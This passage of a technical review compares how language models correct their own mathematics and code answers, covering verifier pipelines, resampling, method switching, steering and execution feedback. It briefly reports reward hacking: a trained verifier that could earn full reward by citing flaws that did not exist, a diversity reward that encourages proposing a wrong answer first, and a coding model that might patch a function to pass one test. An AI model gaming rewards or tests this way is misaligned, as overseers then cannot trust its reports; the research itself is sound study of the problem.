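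4. In an optional step, it rereads the bug report and deletes complaints that don't hold up.
5. It revises the solution using the report, then returns to step 3. If it disagrees with a complaint, it rewrites the passage to prevent the misunderstanding.
6. It accepts a solution only after five clean checks in a row, and gives up if serious problems keep coming back.

The pipeline solved five of the six problems whether Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5 filled all the roles. MathArena, an independent evaluator, had earlier let each model write 32 solutions to each problem and choose its own best. The chosen solutions scored 31.6% for Gemini, 21.4% for Grok and 38.1% for GPT-5. MathArena also tried the pipeline on a 2025 contest for university students, where it raised Gemini's score from 57.7% to 94.5%.

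These are large gains, but error correction may not explain all of them. Gemini could write at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning per query, and it used nearly all of them on the first draft. Step 2 allowed it up to 32,768 more, so part of the improvement may come from having enough tokens to finish. Huang and Yang also ran the whole procedure several times per problem, and they didn't match the compute it used to that of the 32 solutions.

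The grading prompt asks the model to judge a solution as an examiner would, but the description of the method doesn't specify whether the model does this in a fresh context. Huang and Yang report, from long use rather than measurement, that the checker seldom missed a critical error and that running it again usually caught one it had missed.

### Systems with trained checkers

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that prompting alone didn't get their model to assess its own proofs reliably. When the model wrote and assessed a proof in a single response, it tended to call the proof correct even where a separately trained verifier easily found flaws. They therefore trained the model to assess its own proofs.

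Shao and colleagues trained the verifier first. Mathematicians scored sample proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and the verifier received more reward the closer its score came to theirs. It could still receive full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while citing flaws that didn't exist. They therefore trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the flaws in the verifier's reports were real. After they added its judgments to the reward, the average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier itself.

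The proof writer then had to add an assessment to each proof, with the proof counting for 0.76 of its reward and the assessment for 0.24. A model that writes a worthless proof and correctly explains why it fails earns 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect earns nothing.

In the final system, a single model writes and checks the proofs. For the hardest problems, it starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 separate reviews of each. It then revises the best proofs until one passes all 64 reviews, for up to 16 rounds. When reviewing, the model works from the problem, the proof and a grading guide, so it has something close to a fresh context. Human experts judged that the system solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90.

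Google DeepMind's Aletheia applies a similar loop to mathematical research. Luong and Mirrokni (2026) describe its generator, verifier and reviser in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, and *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems* reports that the same model, Gemini 3 Deep Think, runs all three. The reviser repairs minor faults that the verifier finds, but if the verifier finds a critical flaw, the generator starts again. The verifier receives the candidate solution, but the announcement doesn't specify whether it also receives the generator's reasoning.

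In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia on 700 open problems from a database of Erdős's conjectures, and it solved four of them autonomously. Aletheia also searches the web, so its results don't come purely from intrinsic self-correction. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Rethlas, which uses a similar loop with separate agents for writing and checking. Rethlas then passes accepted proofs to another agent that translates them into the proof-checking language Lean.

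The system in Moshkov, Ge and colleagues' *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) is closer to the intrinsic case, since it uses no tools or internet access. It combines three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra: the public model, one trained by imitation on examples of writing, revising and checking proofs, and one trained by reinforcement learning on writing proofs. All three write proofs. The two specially trained versions then check each proof eight times each, independently, and the system accepts a proof only if it is judged perfect all 16 times. If no proof is accepted, the system revises the 16 best using the critiques and tries again, for up to eight rounds. At IMO 2026 it scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold medal threshold.

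| System | Who checks | Context of the check | Training for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad pipeline | The model that wrote the solution | Separate prompt, freshness not specified | None specific to the pipeline |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | The model that wrote the proof | Separate reviews of the finished proof | Yes |
| Aletheia | The model that wrote the solution | Separate role, freshness not specified | Not disclosed |
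| Nemotron | Two separately trained versions of one model | Independent judgments of each proof | One of the two versions |

Moshkov and colleagues tested the checkers on 300 proofs, using scores from three other companies' models as the standard. The public version accepted 31.6% of the wrong proofs, the reinforcement-learning version 12.4%, and the imitation-trained version 4.5%. When both specialized versions had to accept a proof, the rate of false acceptance fell to 1.1%, but 81.3% of the correct proofs were also rejected.

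In an ordinary self-correction loop, that much rejection would greatly reduce accuracy. Here, a rejected proof stays in the pool, and the system can revise it or submit it at the end if it finds nothing better. Accepting a flawed proof does more harm because it can end the search. Because the system keeps the original alongside each revision, it is mostly not limited by the break-even ratio that applies when every new answer replaces the old one.

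Three of its four solutions that earned full marks at the contest came from the first round, before any revision, though checking helped to select them. Revision mattered more on 30 practice problems. When the public version did all the writing, checking and revising itself, the number of problems with an accepted proof rose from 5 after the first round to 23 after eight rounds.

The checkers also shared some mistakes. At the contest, the system's own checkers and the jury of outside models both estimated a total of about 32 points. The official score was 30, and the difference came entirely from Problems 3 and 6. On the practice problems, one proof used an invalid symmetry argument and reached an answer that a counterexample refuted, yet it received perfect scores in all 24 judgments from the three Nemotron versions.

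### Refining an answer compared with sampling again

Revision should be compared with using the extra calls for new attempts. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had four small open models each write eight solutions per mathematics problem. Each model then put its solutions through four rounds of rewriting, critique and correction, and a majority vote over the results decided the final answer. This beat a plain vote over eight samples in most tests. Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 47.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on olympiad problems, and from 29.4% to 58.0% for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH500, a 500-problem selection from MATH.

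In the comparison, both procedures start with eight samples, but a plain vote takes only those eight calls, while refinement takes 8 + 8 × 4 × 3 = 104. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't an equal-compute comparison. They also show that extra samples bring little variety. On one contest, the solutions fell into about 1.2 groups of similar reasoning with two samples and only about 2.5 with 32. A vote over 104 samples might therefore add little, but they didn't run one.

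They also argue that voting can't remove random slips, because every new sample carries the same risk, but this seems wrong. If a model normally answers a question correctly but slips in one attempt out of ten, the slips will rarely outnumber the right answers in a vote. To have a clear advantage over voting, refinement needs to correct errors that recur across samples.

The largest gain, 28.6 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH500, came mostly from letting the model rewrite its solution. Without the critique, the model still reached 55.6%, so the critique accounts for only 2.4 of those points.

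The Nemotron practice problems provide better evidence that revision helps. For one specialist, doubling first-round proofs from 128 to 256 per problem raised the total score from 135 to 139 out of 210. A full search by the same specialist, with up to seven rounds of revision and up to 1,024 proofs per problem in total, scored 180. If each further doubling of first-round proofs added another four points, 1,024 of them would score only about 147. This estimate is rough because the figures come from separate runs with different amounts of checking, but the gap of about 33 points is wide.

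### Finding the faulty step

Samanta and colleagues tested whether models can find the faulty step once they know their answer is wrong. They used eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters and six tests of mathematics, science and everyday reasoning. When an answer key identified the wrong answers, a loop of locating the first error, cutting the reasoning back to that point and continuing from there produced gains of 20–40%. Because of the key, this result measures how well models repair wrong answers, but not how well they detect them.

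The models found their errors more easily when they wrote one labelled step at a time. With labelled steps, 60–80% of the cuts removed all the faulty reasoning, compared with 30–45% when the models wrote freely and then quoted the passage they identified as wrong. Samanta and colleagues checked the cuts against the answers of three stronger models, which all chose the same step in only 51% of cases. The comparison between the two formats is therefore more reliable than the percentages themselves.

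Without the answer key, the loop did more harm than good, so Samanta and colleagues tried asking for nine verdicts on each answer and revising it only if all nine were "wrong." This reduced the share of right answers changed to wrong ones from 10.9% to 6.0%, but it also reduced the share of wrong answers fixed from 6.2% to 3.5%.

How the loop ended was a better guide. When the model accepted an answer, the loop had spoiled 2.5% of right answers and fixed 6.4% of wrong ones. When the model judged an answer wrong but couldn't find the faulty step, the loop had spoiled 51.3% of right answers, and when the loop ran out of rounds, it had spoiled 77.4%. The final version of the method returns to the first answer in those two cases. With this rule, revision raised accuracy overall, and the method beat two other self-correction procedures on every model except the smallest. The researchers chose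 the rule after seeing which endings did the most damage, so it may work less well on new tasks.

### Whether reasoning models mostly confirm their first answer

The main evidence against self-correction is Kang and colleagues' finding that reasoning models mostly confirm their first answers. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model marked the candidate answers, and human judges approved 94% of a sample of 426 marks. Kang and colleagues counted the text between consecutive candidate answers as a reflection.

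Usually fewer than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one, but this figure understates how well reflections work because it includes the many that follow a right answer and have nothing to correct. Reflections also did more good than harm, unlike most of the revisions in the 2023 experiments. In all eight models, the final answers were more accurate than the first candidates by 1.4 to 3.5 points, though reflections used a large share of the tokens, between 16.8% and 47.8%.

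The measure misses checks made before the first candidate answer. If a model notices a bad equation halfway through, replaces it and then reaches the right answer, Kang and colleagues count this as a correct first try. On harder problems, the first candidate answer came later in the text, so the measure left out more of the reasoning and perhaps more of the checking.

Their training experiment leaves the same question open. They trained two models on solutions that stopped after the first candidate answer and on solutions that continued to the sixth, keeping the total number of tokens the same. The longer solutions raised final accuracy by about four points more than the shorter ones. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that difference, and later reflections for only 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer solutions exposed the models to more varied reasoning. The models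 may also have learned to check their steps earlier, which would improve their first answers.

In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how four reasoning models check intermediate results throughout their solutions. They had GPT-5 label the solution steps, and about 85–95% of the checks only confirmed earlier work. If the other 5–15% were corrections, a solution with 20 checks would still contain one to three corrections on average. Long and colleagues put changes of strategy in a separate category, so this estimate leaves out cases where a model abandons a bad approach.

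Most of the confirming checks seem unnecessary. When Long and colleagues discouraged the kinds of checks that had rarely found errors, the models used up to 20.3% fewer tokens and stayed about as accurate. The researchers did not discourage changes of strategy, because they considered them crucial for correcting a solution that was going wrong.

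## The case for checking with a different method

Some researchers have built self-correction procedures around changing strategy. They argue that a check should solve or test the problem by a different method from the one that produced the answer, because every method has its own weak points. When two methods give different answers, at least one is wrong, and the step where they first disagree is a good place to look for the mistake.

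### What a disagreement is worth

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly with one method, then answers all of them again with another. The second answer matches 680 of the right answers and 40 of the wrong ones. Of these 720 matching answers, 94% are right, so agreement is good evidence. If the second method had instead repeated 150 of the wrong answers, as a same-method check might, agreement would be very weak evidence, because only 82% of the matching answers would be right, compared with 80% of the model's first answers.

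The other 280 answers are harder to deal with because the first answer is wrong in 160 cases, but in 120 it is right and the second method has failed. A model that always switched to the second answer would lose 120 right answers and gain at most 160. Much of the benefit therefore depends on how the model settles the disagreement.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Plan, Verify and Switch*, measured how much methods differ in the problems they fail on. They had GPT-3.5 solve the same mathematics problems in prose, as a Python program, and as a set of linear equations. Outside software ran the programs and solved the equations, so the experiment goes beyond intrinsic self-correction. GSM-hard is GSM8K with larger numbers, and Algebra is a set of 222 word problems that can be solved with equations.

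| Test | Prose | Program | Equations | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.2% | 77.2% | 63.8% | 92.5% |
| GSM-hard | 42.4% | 61.8% | 53.8% | 74.3% |
| Algebra | 81.5% | 62.5% | 82.3% | 95.5% |

Larger numbers nearly halve the accuracy of prose reasoning, where the model does the arithmetic itself, and hurt programs much less. Programs do badly on algebra. But the three methods also fail on many of the same problems. If their failures were independent, all three would miss about 1.6% of GSM8K problems. The actual figure was 7.5%. Some problems are hard for the model whichever method it uses, and a few may have a wrong answer in the answer key.

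Zhu and colleagues sort errors by how often a model repeats them, and ask a teacher model for a different kind of correction for each type. For stubborn errors, they request several approaches, such as an alternative method or a new way of framing the problem. For inconsistent errors, they request complete solutions in different frameworks, such as equations or working backwards. For sporadic errors, the teacher keeps the correct part of the solution and changes as little as possible. The corrections serve as training examples. Matching the correction to the type of error is a design choice, but a sensible one, since a slip doesn't need a new method.

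### What each method can expose

Step-by-step deduction starts from the facts in the question and works towards the answer. A checker that follows it line by line can find the exact line with a wrong formula or an invalid step, provided it knows the right formula. It can also catch a misreading if it rereads the question. In *MatSciBench*, 15.2% of the successful corrections from an ordinary review fixed a reading error.

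Substitution starts from the answer, so it can expose an error even when each line of the algebra looks sound. For example, squaring both sides of √(x + 6) = x leads to x = 3 and x = −2, but putting −2 back into the original equation gives 2 = −2, so −2 isn't a solution. However, substitution tests only the answers that the solver has found. Dividing x² = 5x by x gives x = 5, which passes, but misses the solution x = 0. Substitution can also leave part of the question untested. If the task is to find the smallest positive number divisible by both 4 and 6, then 24 passes a test of divisibility, although the answer is 12.

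Decomposition helps when the error came from a shortcut over the whole problem, as in the car example. Its weak point is combining the parts. For example, 15 of the numbers from 1 to 30 are divisible by 2, and 10 are divisible by 3. Adding these correct counts gives 25 numbers divisible by 2 or 3, but there are only 20, because the sum counts the multiples of 6 twice.

Dividing a solution into labelled steps also makes retries less repetitive. Among problems that took several rounds of correction, Samanta and colleagues found that retries from a labelled step changed the original answer 77.5% of the time, compared with 58.9% when the models wrote freely. The models retried after receiving feedback, based on an answer key, that they were wrong. A changed answer may still come from the same method.

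Translating a problem into equations or a program makes the model define every quantity, and software then does the arithmetic exactly. Mistakes in the translation survive, since a program that wrongly averages two speeds still runs. Liu and colleagues give an example with an unknown number of insects. In prose, the model set up the right equations but miscalculated. In Python, every variable needs a value, so the model made one up and the program went wrong. With linear equations, the model could leave the number unknown until the solver found it.

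Whether two methods complement each other also depends on the model. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) studies picture puzzles whose solution is the rule that separates two sets of images. With Claude, program checks worked better for rules about similarity and spatial position, while prose reasoning worked better for abstract concepts and numbers. Combining the two improved results in nearly every category. With GPT-4o, which may be worse at writing such programs, program checks did clearly worse than prose, and combining the two helped less.

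### Backward checking

Backward checking applies substitution to word problems. Suppose a shop packs pens into 12 boxes of 8 and has 20 left over, and a model answers that there were 116 pens. The checker replaces the 8 with X and solves for X, assuming a total of 116. Since (116 − 20)/12 = 8, X matches the original number and the answer passes. An answer of 106 would make X about 7.2, so it would fail.

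*Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (2022) used this to choose among several candidate answers. The model rewrites the question and a candidate as a statement, hides one condition, and tries to recover it. The method selects the candidate whose recovered values best match the hidden ones. For questions without numbers, the model judges whether the candidate and the conditions can be true together. *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (2023) dropped the rewriting step, where models sometimes made mistakes, and counted how often the model recovered the exact number.

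Later papers used backward checking within the self-correction loop. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Key Condition Verification* (2024), the model hides one key condition in the question and tries to recover it from its answer. If it succeeds, it keeps the answer. If not, it adds the answer to a list of probably wrong ones and tries again. In *ProgCo* (2025), the model writes a short program that tests the answer against the conditions in the question, then steps through the program itself instead of running it. This keeps the check intrinsic but loses the exact arithmetic that running the program would provide.

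A failed backward check doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, because the model may have made its mistake while recovering the hidden number. So when a check fails, *BiVerify* (2026) revises either the solution or the plan for checking it. It alternates between forward and backward checks of the same solution. Besides substitution, the backward checks cover ranges, counts, and whether a claimed maximum is one. However, the backward check uses a different method in the same context, with the whole first solution still visible to the model.

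### Plan, Verify and Switch

Most self-correction loops of 2023 had the model retry with the method it had just used. Liu and colleagues' procedure discards a failed attempt and changes method:

1. The model chooses the most suitable of the three methods: prose, program or equations.
2. It solves the problem with that method.
3. Software runs the program or solves the equations. An error message counts as a failure.
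4. If there is no error message, the model sees the answer and the value of each variable, but not the expressions that produced them. It writes conditions that these values should meet according to the question, and software tests them.
5. After a failure, the model starts afresh with one of the remaining methods. It keeps the first answer that passes, or the last one if none does.

Liu and colleagues hide the expressions in step 4 so that the checker won't just follow the solver's reasoning. This is a form of substitution and works only for programs and equations.

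About 23% of the programs for GSM8K gave a wrong answer, but only 2.4% failed to run. Testing only for error messages therefore accepted 89.5% of the wrong answers from programs, and 32.7% of those from equations. Adding the conditions lowered these rates to 41.0% and 16.7%, but it also rejected 16.5% of the right answers from programs and 20.0% of those from equations. Overall accuracy rose from 80.4% to 82.7%. Rejecting a right answer does less harm here than in an ordinary loop, because another method may reach the same answer.

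Across nine tests, the full procedure averaged 84.6%, compared with 79.1% for prose, the best single method on average. It gained most on Algebra, 7.6 points over the best single method, and lost slightly on two easy tests with little left to fix. A simpler version for the competition problems in MATH used only prose and programs, with no test of conditions. It gained 15.9 points in number theory but only 0.9 in geometry, where a second method helped little because the model had solved just 8.8% of the problems using programs alone.

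To see whether switching methods mattered, Liu and colleagues also gave the model up to three attempts with programs alone. It solved 78.4% of GSM8K problems, compared with 82.7% with switching. At least one of the three program attempts was right on 84.1% of the problems, while at least one of the three methods was right on 92.7%.

This comparison favors switching in two ways. The model always took the most likely next token, which left repeated attempts little room to vary. Those attempts also used programs, which were not the model's best method on this test. A single prose solution reached 80.2%, so repeated attempts in prose would have been a stronger baseline. Reviewing an answer with the same method did help a little. When Liu and colleagues added one round of self-review within each method before any switch, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 82.7% to 84.5%.

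They also compared switching with a vote that took one answer from each of the three methods. The vote averaged 82.6%, two points lower than switching, and took more computation because it always ran all three. On Algebra it reached only 79.7%, lower than equations alone, because the weaker methods could outvote the best one. But the vote already mixes methods, so the result doesn't settle whether switching beats ordinary self-consistency.

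### Self-Contrast

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Contrast*, started by asking why ordinary review fails. When GPT-3.5 reviewed its answers to GSM8K, it fixed 48 wrong answers, left 269 wrong and spoiled 52 right ones. The researchers then had it review the same answers several times and read the feedback by hand. Among the answers that stayed wrong, the model saw nothing to revise in 53.5% of cases, and in another 45.3% its feedback changed from one review to the next. They suspected that a model might find it easier to compare two solutions than to judge one, and designed a procedure around comparison:

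1. The model writes several prompts for the question, usually four, each with a different role, personality or style of thinking.
2. It answers the question under each prompt.
3. A clustering program groups similar responses and keeps one from each group.
4. The model compares the remaining responses in pairs and explains where and why they differ.
5. It turns the differences into a checklist, with items such as rechecking a calculation or rereading what the question asks.
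6. It uses the checklist to revise the responses so that their answers agree.

GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76.6% with a single answer to 84.4%. Compared with ordinary review, the number of correct answers changed to wrong ones fell from 52 to 11, and the number of wrong answers that stayed wrong fell from 269 to 186.

The most informative test used 200 GSM8K problems. For each, human annotators supplied a correct solution, two wrong solutions with similar errors, and a third wrong solution with a different error. The model saw one or two of these solutions, then reflected and answered.

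| Solutions the model saw | Accuracy after reflection |
|---|---|
| One wrong | 70.1% |
| Two wrong, with a similar error | 70.9% |
| Two wrong, with different errors | 75.5% |
| One right and one wrong | 83.6% |

A second solution with the same error added almost nothing, as expected from the argument. Two solutions with different errors helped more, even though both were wrong. But the two conditions differed by only about nine problems, and the test varied the errors in the solutions but not necessarily the methods.

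The model also hadn't made these errors itself. GPT-3.5 could solve about three-quarters of GSM8K unaided, so it could probably have solved most of these problems by ignoring what it was shown. That would explain why it got 70.1% right after reading a wrong solution but had fixed only about 15% of its own wrong answers. The test is good evidence that contrast helps a model notice errors, but poor evidence about the errors it tends to make itself. Even when shown a right solution, the model ended up wrong about one time in six.

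The invented perspectives account for at most 2.6 of the 7.8 points gained. When Zhang, Shen and colleagues replaced them with plain samples from one prompt, accuracy peaked at 81.8% with five samples, so comparing ordinary samples accounts for 5.2 points of the gain. Leaving out the checklist lowered the mathematics score by 3.5 points. Giving a model a new role or personality may not change its method, and whether such prompts produce real variety is a separate question.

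On GSM8K, a majority vote over eight samples, one call each, scored 83.5%. This was close to Self-Contrast, which scored 84.4% with an average of 7.8 calls, a difference of about 12 problems out of 1,319. The gap was wider on SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems, where the vote scored 84.6% and Self-Contrast scored 89.0%. For Llama-2-7B, the weakest model, the vote did slightly better on both tests.

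Counting calls probably understates how much compute Self-Contrast uses, because its later calls take several solutions as input. But Zhang, Shen and colleagues ran everything at a temperature of 0.2. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and a low setting makes samples more alike, which makes voting among them less effective. A fairer comparison could therefore shift the near-tie on GSM8K in either direction.

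### What counts as a change of method

More recent projects try to build variety into the model, by training it or by intervening while it writes. They need a way to tell a change of method from further steps in the same method, which are easy to confuse. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a rubric with worked examples. It counts a change of method when a solver tries to solve x² − 5x − 14 = 0 by completing the square, finds it awkward and turns to factoring, but not when a solver simplifies 3/√27 in several steps.

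*SHAPE of Thinking* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) labels smaller moves and sorts them into eleven families, such as working backwards, splitting into cases and checking. In one example, 120 chickens and rabbits have 328 legs in total. The solver writes two equations, tries a few possible numbers of rabbits, decides this will take too long, and returns to the equations to find 76 chickens and 44 rabbits. The solver makes at least three moves, but the answer comes from one method.

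Using different moves doesn't guarantee a sound method either. Song, Song and colleagues gave six models competition problems with small changes, some of which made the usual approach fail. The models changed their mix of moves more on those problems than on harmless variations, but solved fewer of them. Qwen3-8B, for instance, solved 94% of the harmless variations and 84% of the problems that required a new approach.

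### Training on varied solutions

In *Fine-Tuning on Diverse Reasoning Chains Drives Within-Inference CoT Refinement in LLMs* (2024), Puerto, Chubakov and colleagues trained models to write several solutions in one response, so that earlier solutions could inform later ones. The paper appeared at the ACL 2025 conference, but its models date from 2023. GPT-3.5 wrote the training solutions in response to four differently worded prompts per question, including "Let's think step by step." The researchers kept only the solutions that reached the right answer and joined those for each question into a single example. They trained comparison models on the same solutions as separate examples. The prompts varied in wording, but the procedure did not ensure that the solutions used different methods.

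The four main models, with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, had average scores about two points higher than those of the comparison models. On the development data, writing a second solution raised the score by 0.8 to 1.5 points, while a third and fourth added nothing on average.

Puerto and colleagues then read 31 cases in which Llama-2-7B was wrong when it wrote one solution and right when it wrote two. In 21 of them, the first solution was the same in both runs. The second solution followed a different pattern of reasoning in 15 of those 21 and made a smaller repair in the other six. This shows some real variety among the successes, but they didn't do the same analysis for cases where a second solution spoiled a right answer. For both of the main Llama models, an ordinary vote over four samples scored higher than the new procedure.

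DiScO, which Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Diverse Thinking Schemata Elicit Better Reasoning in Large Language Models*, rewards variety within one long solution. The researchers first fine-tuned reasoning models on 840 solutions in which another model had marked two things: transitions, where the reasoning shifts, and candidate answers. The models learned to add these marks as they wrote. Reinforcement learning then gave each solution two points for a right final answer, up to one point for correct formatting, and a diversity reward of

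D = 0.1A + 0.1T + 0.2U + 0.3C

Here A is the number of candidate answers, T the number of transitions, U the number of distinct candidates, and C the number of correct candidates. The cap is 20 for T and 15 for each of the other counts, so that a model can't earn unlimited reward by adding marks.

None of the four reward terms depends on how many methods a solution uses. Ignoring transitions, a solution that proposes only the right candidate earns 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6, while one that proposes a wrong candidate and then the right one earns 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.9. The reward therefore encourages a model to give a wrong answer first, even when it could have given the right one immediately.

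Human annotators compared solutions from the 7-billion-parameter model before and after training. On 50 problems from MATH, the trained model recovered from 87.5% of its wrong first candidates, up from 21.4%. On the 2024 AIME, a harder American competition, the rate rose from 5.6% to 27.3%. But judging from the published percentages, wrong first candidates also became more common on MATH, rising from 14 to 24 out of 50, and on GSM8K, rising from 11 to 19 out of 50. On the AIME, they fell from 18 to 11 out of 30. Some of the extra recoveries on MATH and GSM8K therefore probably involve wrong candidates that the reward had encouraged.

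The annotators also found that the starting model abandoned a right candidate on 9 of the 50 MATH problems, while the trained model never did. That improvement is harder to attribute to extra wrong candidates. Part of it may come from more orderly writing, since the starting model often got stuck repeating the same passage.

Ordinary reinforcement learning is a fairer baseline than the starting model. The same training without the diversity reward averaged 73.8% on five mathematics tests for the 7-billion-parameter model and 82.3% for a 32-billion-parameter one. DiScO reached 80.4% and 88.2%, or 78.3% and 87.4% without two extra steps that cut back overlong solutions. The smaller model's gain looks more convincing, because a version of the larger model trained on unmarked solutions and then with ordinary reinforcement learning scored 85.9%, only a point or two below DiScO.

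Liang and colleagues checked whether the transitions were real. Two annotators read 100 solutions and judged that 83% of the marks showed a genuine shift in reasoning, such as a move from numerical work to algebra. The definition of a shift also covered dropping an earlier hypothesis, which a solver can do without changing method.

### Steering the strategy after a wrong answer

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, changed a model's strategy by altering its internal state. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks this state into many components, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. The researchers looked for components linked to five strategies: restating the problem, planning, going back to an earlier step, trying an assumption, and verifying a result by another method or with special cases. Only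 the last involves a change of method, and not always. To steer the model, they add the chosen component to its state at each token:

x′ = x + αf

In this formula, x is the state, f is the component's direction and α sets the strength.

One example shows why the researchers didn't simply make certain words more likely. A model was testing values of m one after another. When they raised the probability of words such as "another," the model wrote that it would check "m=another value" and went on testing values as before. When they added the component for verification, the model began to consider another approach to the problem.

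They then tried to correct wrong answers by adding the word "wait" to the end of the failed reasoning, letting the model continue, and having a small trained network choose which component to add. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each procedure fixed. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model and test | Asked to reflect | "Wait" alone | "Wait" with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
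| R1-Llama-8B, MATH500 | 14% | 21% | 33% |
| R1-Llama-8B, AIME 2025 | 1% | 1% | 6% |
| R1-Llama-8B, GPQA | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 10% | 18% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 4% | 7% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 7% | 5% | 12% |

Steering beat "wait" alone in every row, by about seven points on average, although the margins of error overlap in some rows. These rates pool all five strategies, so they don't show how much of the gain came from trying another method. Fang and colleagues also ran a small test in which they suppressed the verification strategy while R1-Llama-8B worked on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The strategy appeared 30% less often, and accuracy fell from 46.7% to 43.3%, a difference of one problem.

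The rescue experiment included only wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how many right answers steering would make wrong. R1-Llama-8B gave 495 wrong answers in eight attempts at each of the 500 MATH problems, an accuracy of 87.6%. Fixing a third of the wrong answers would add about four points. But a user without an answer key would have to steer the right answers too, and the gain would disappear if steering made about one in twenty of them wrong.

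## The case for trusting only evidence from outside the model

When a model checks an answer by substituting it back into the problem, it uses a different method, but it still does the arithmetic and judges whether the answer fits. Bias toward its earlier answer may lead it to make a mistake that makes the answer appear to fit. Some researchers therefore trust a check only if something outside the model determines the result. They would accept an executed program, a calculator, a retrieved document, a measurement or a proof checker.

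A check from outside the model can be useful without adding new facts. A calculator is useful because it returns 3,901 for 47 × 83 regardless of the model's answer.

### The 2024 survey

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for this position in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of research up to May 2024. They found no major study in which prompting alone had led models to correct themselves on general tasks under fair conditions. Many apparent successes relied on an answer key or a weak first prompt, flaws that Huang and colleagues had pointed out. Correction did work when a reliable outside tool supplied the feedback. They concluded that models can usually repair an answer given good feedback, but have trouble producing that feedback themselves.

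They also warned that a tool can make correction look better than it is. If a model can search the web only when it revises, its answers may improve only because searching helps, and it could have searched before its first answer. Running code is a fairer test because the model has to write a program before it can run one.

The survey doesn't support the strictest version of the view. Kamoi and colleagues accepted that models can correct themselves without tools when checking is much easier than answering. A model that has listed politicians born in New York, for example, can check the names one at a time. They also found that training on large amounts of data enables self-correction. The proof-writing systems of 2025 and 2026 are further evidence of this.

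Later work gave another reason to distrust a model's feedback on its own answers. *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, an article in Communications of the ACM, describes a study in which Liangming Pan and colleagues tested six models on translation, writing and mathematics problems. All six favored their own output, and the bias grew with each round of revision. Revision often improved the wording but not the quality of the answer. Larger models were less biased.

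### How execution feedback works

Execution feedback is the text that a computer returns after running a model's program. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) describes the usual cycle for coding agents, which are models that can issue commands to a computer. Suppose the task is to write a function that takes the outward and return speeds of a trip and gives the average speed:

1. The model writes the function. It adds the two speeds and halves the sum.
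2. The model writes a command that runs the function on a set of tests. One test supplies 30 and 60 and expects 40.
3. The computer runs the function, gets 45 and reports that the test failed. If the program had crashed, the computer would have returned an error message and a record of where the crash happened.
4. The report enters the model's context. The model either revises the function and runs it again, or submits it.

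Only the third step happens outside the model. The model still has to work out why 45 is wrong, and it may misread the report or patch the function to return 40 for this one case. Each run also takes time, and long reports use tokens.

The feedback is most specific when the program won't compile, meaning the computer can't translate it into runnable form. In *PROBE* (2026), compiler messages helped models more than a worked example did. The gains were largest in Rust, a language whose compiler gives detailed messages and in which the models' first attempts often failed to compile. The general-purpose model Qwen2.5-14B gained the most, with its pass rate rising by seven percentage points. However, compiler messages can't reveal a wrong formula, because a function that wrongly averages two speeds still compiles.

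### Correction with and without execution

*Feedback Over Form* (2026) compared small models' single attempts at programming tasks with attempts they revised after seeing their code run. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short tasks, Llama 3.2 3B rose from 46.7% to 57.3%. On 427 tasks from a similar set, MBPP, it rose from 59.9% to 67.0%. Both gains were far larger than the variation between runs. Adding a second model to the revision process made no difference, with scores of 57.1% and 67.2%. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which specializes in code, gained only about four and three points, which could be due to chance.

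The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the feedback from that of a second attempt, since revision gives the model both. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) separated them by letting small code models start afresh without seeing the failed program or the feedback. These fresh attempts did better than repair. Feedback hurt the smallest models and made little difference to those with 7 billion parameters. This is evidence against using execution feedback to guide repair, but not against running tests to choose among fresh attempts.

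Stronger models may make better use of the reports. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) gave four models error messages and details of failed tests on 32 problems. All four improved, and the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini improved more steadily than DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini. But the researchers had chosen the problems that models failed most often. Some of those failures were probably bad luck, so scores would have risen somewhat on a second try even without feedback.

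Training can also teach a model to use external feedback. *MURPHY* (2025) rewarded Qwen3-4B for solving programming problems over several rounds of feedback, and reported gains of 4.4 points on medium problems and 4.2 on hard ones by the fifth round.

### Programs that the model runs in its own text

In *ProgCo*, the model steps through its own checking program. One problem asks for the original price of a book that cost $19.50 after a 25% discount. The program subtracts a quarter from the proposed price and compares the result with $19.50, so the correct answer, $26, passes.

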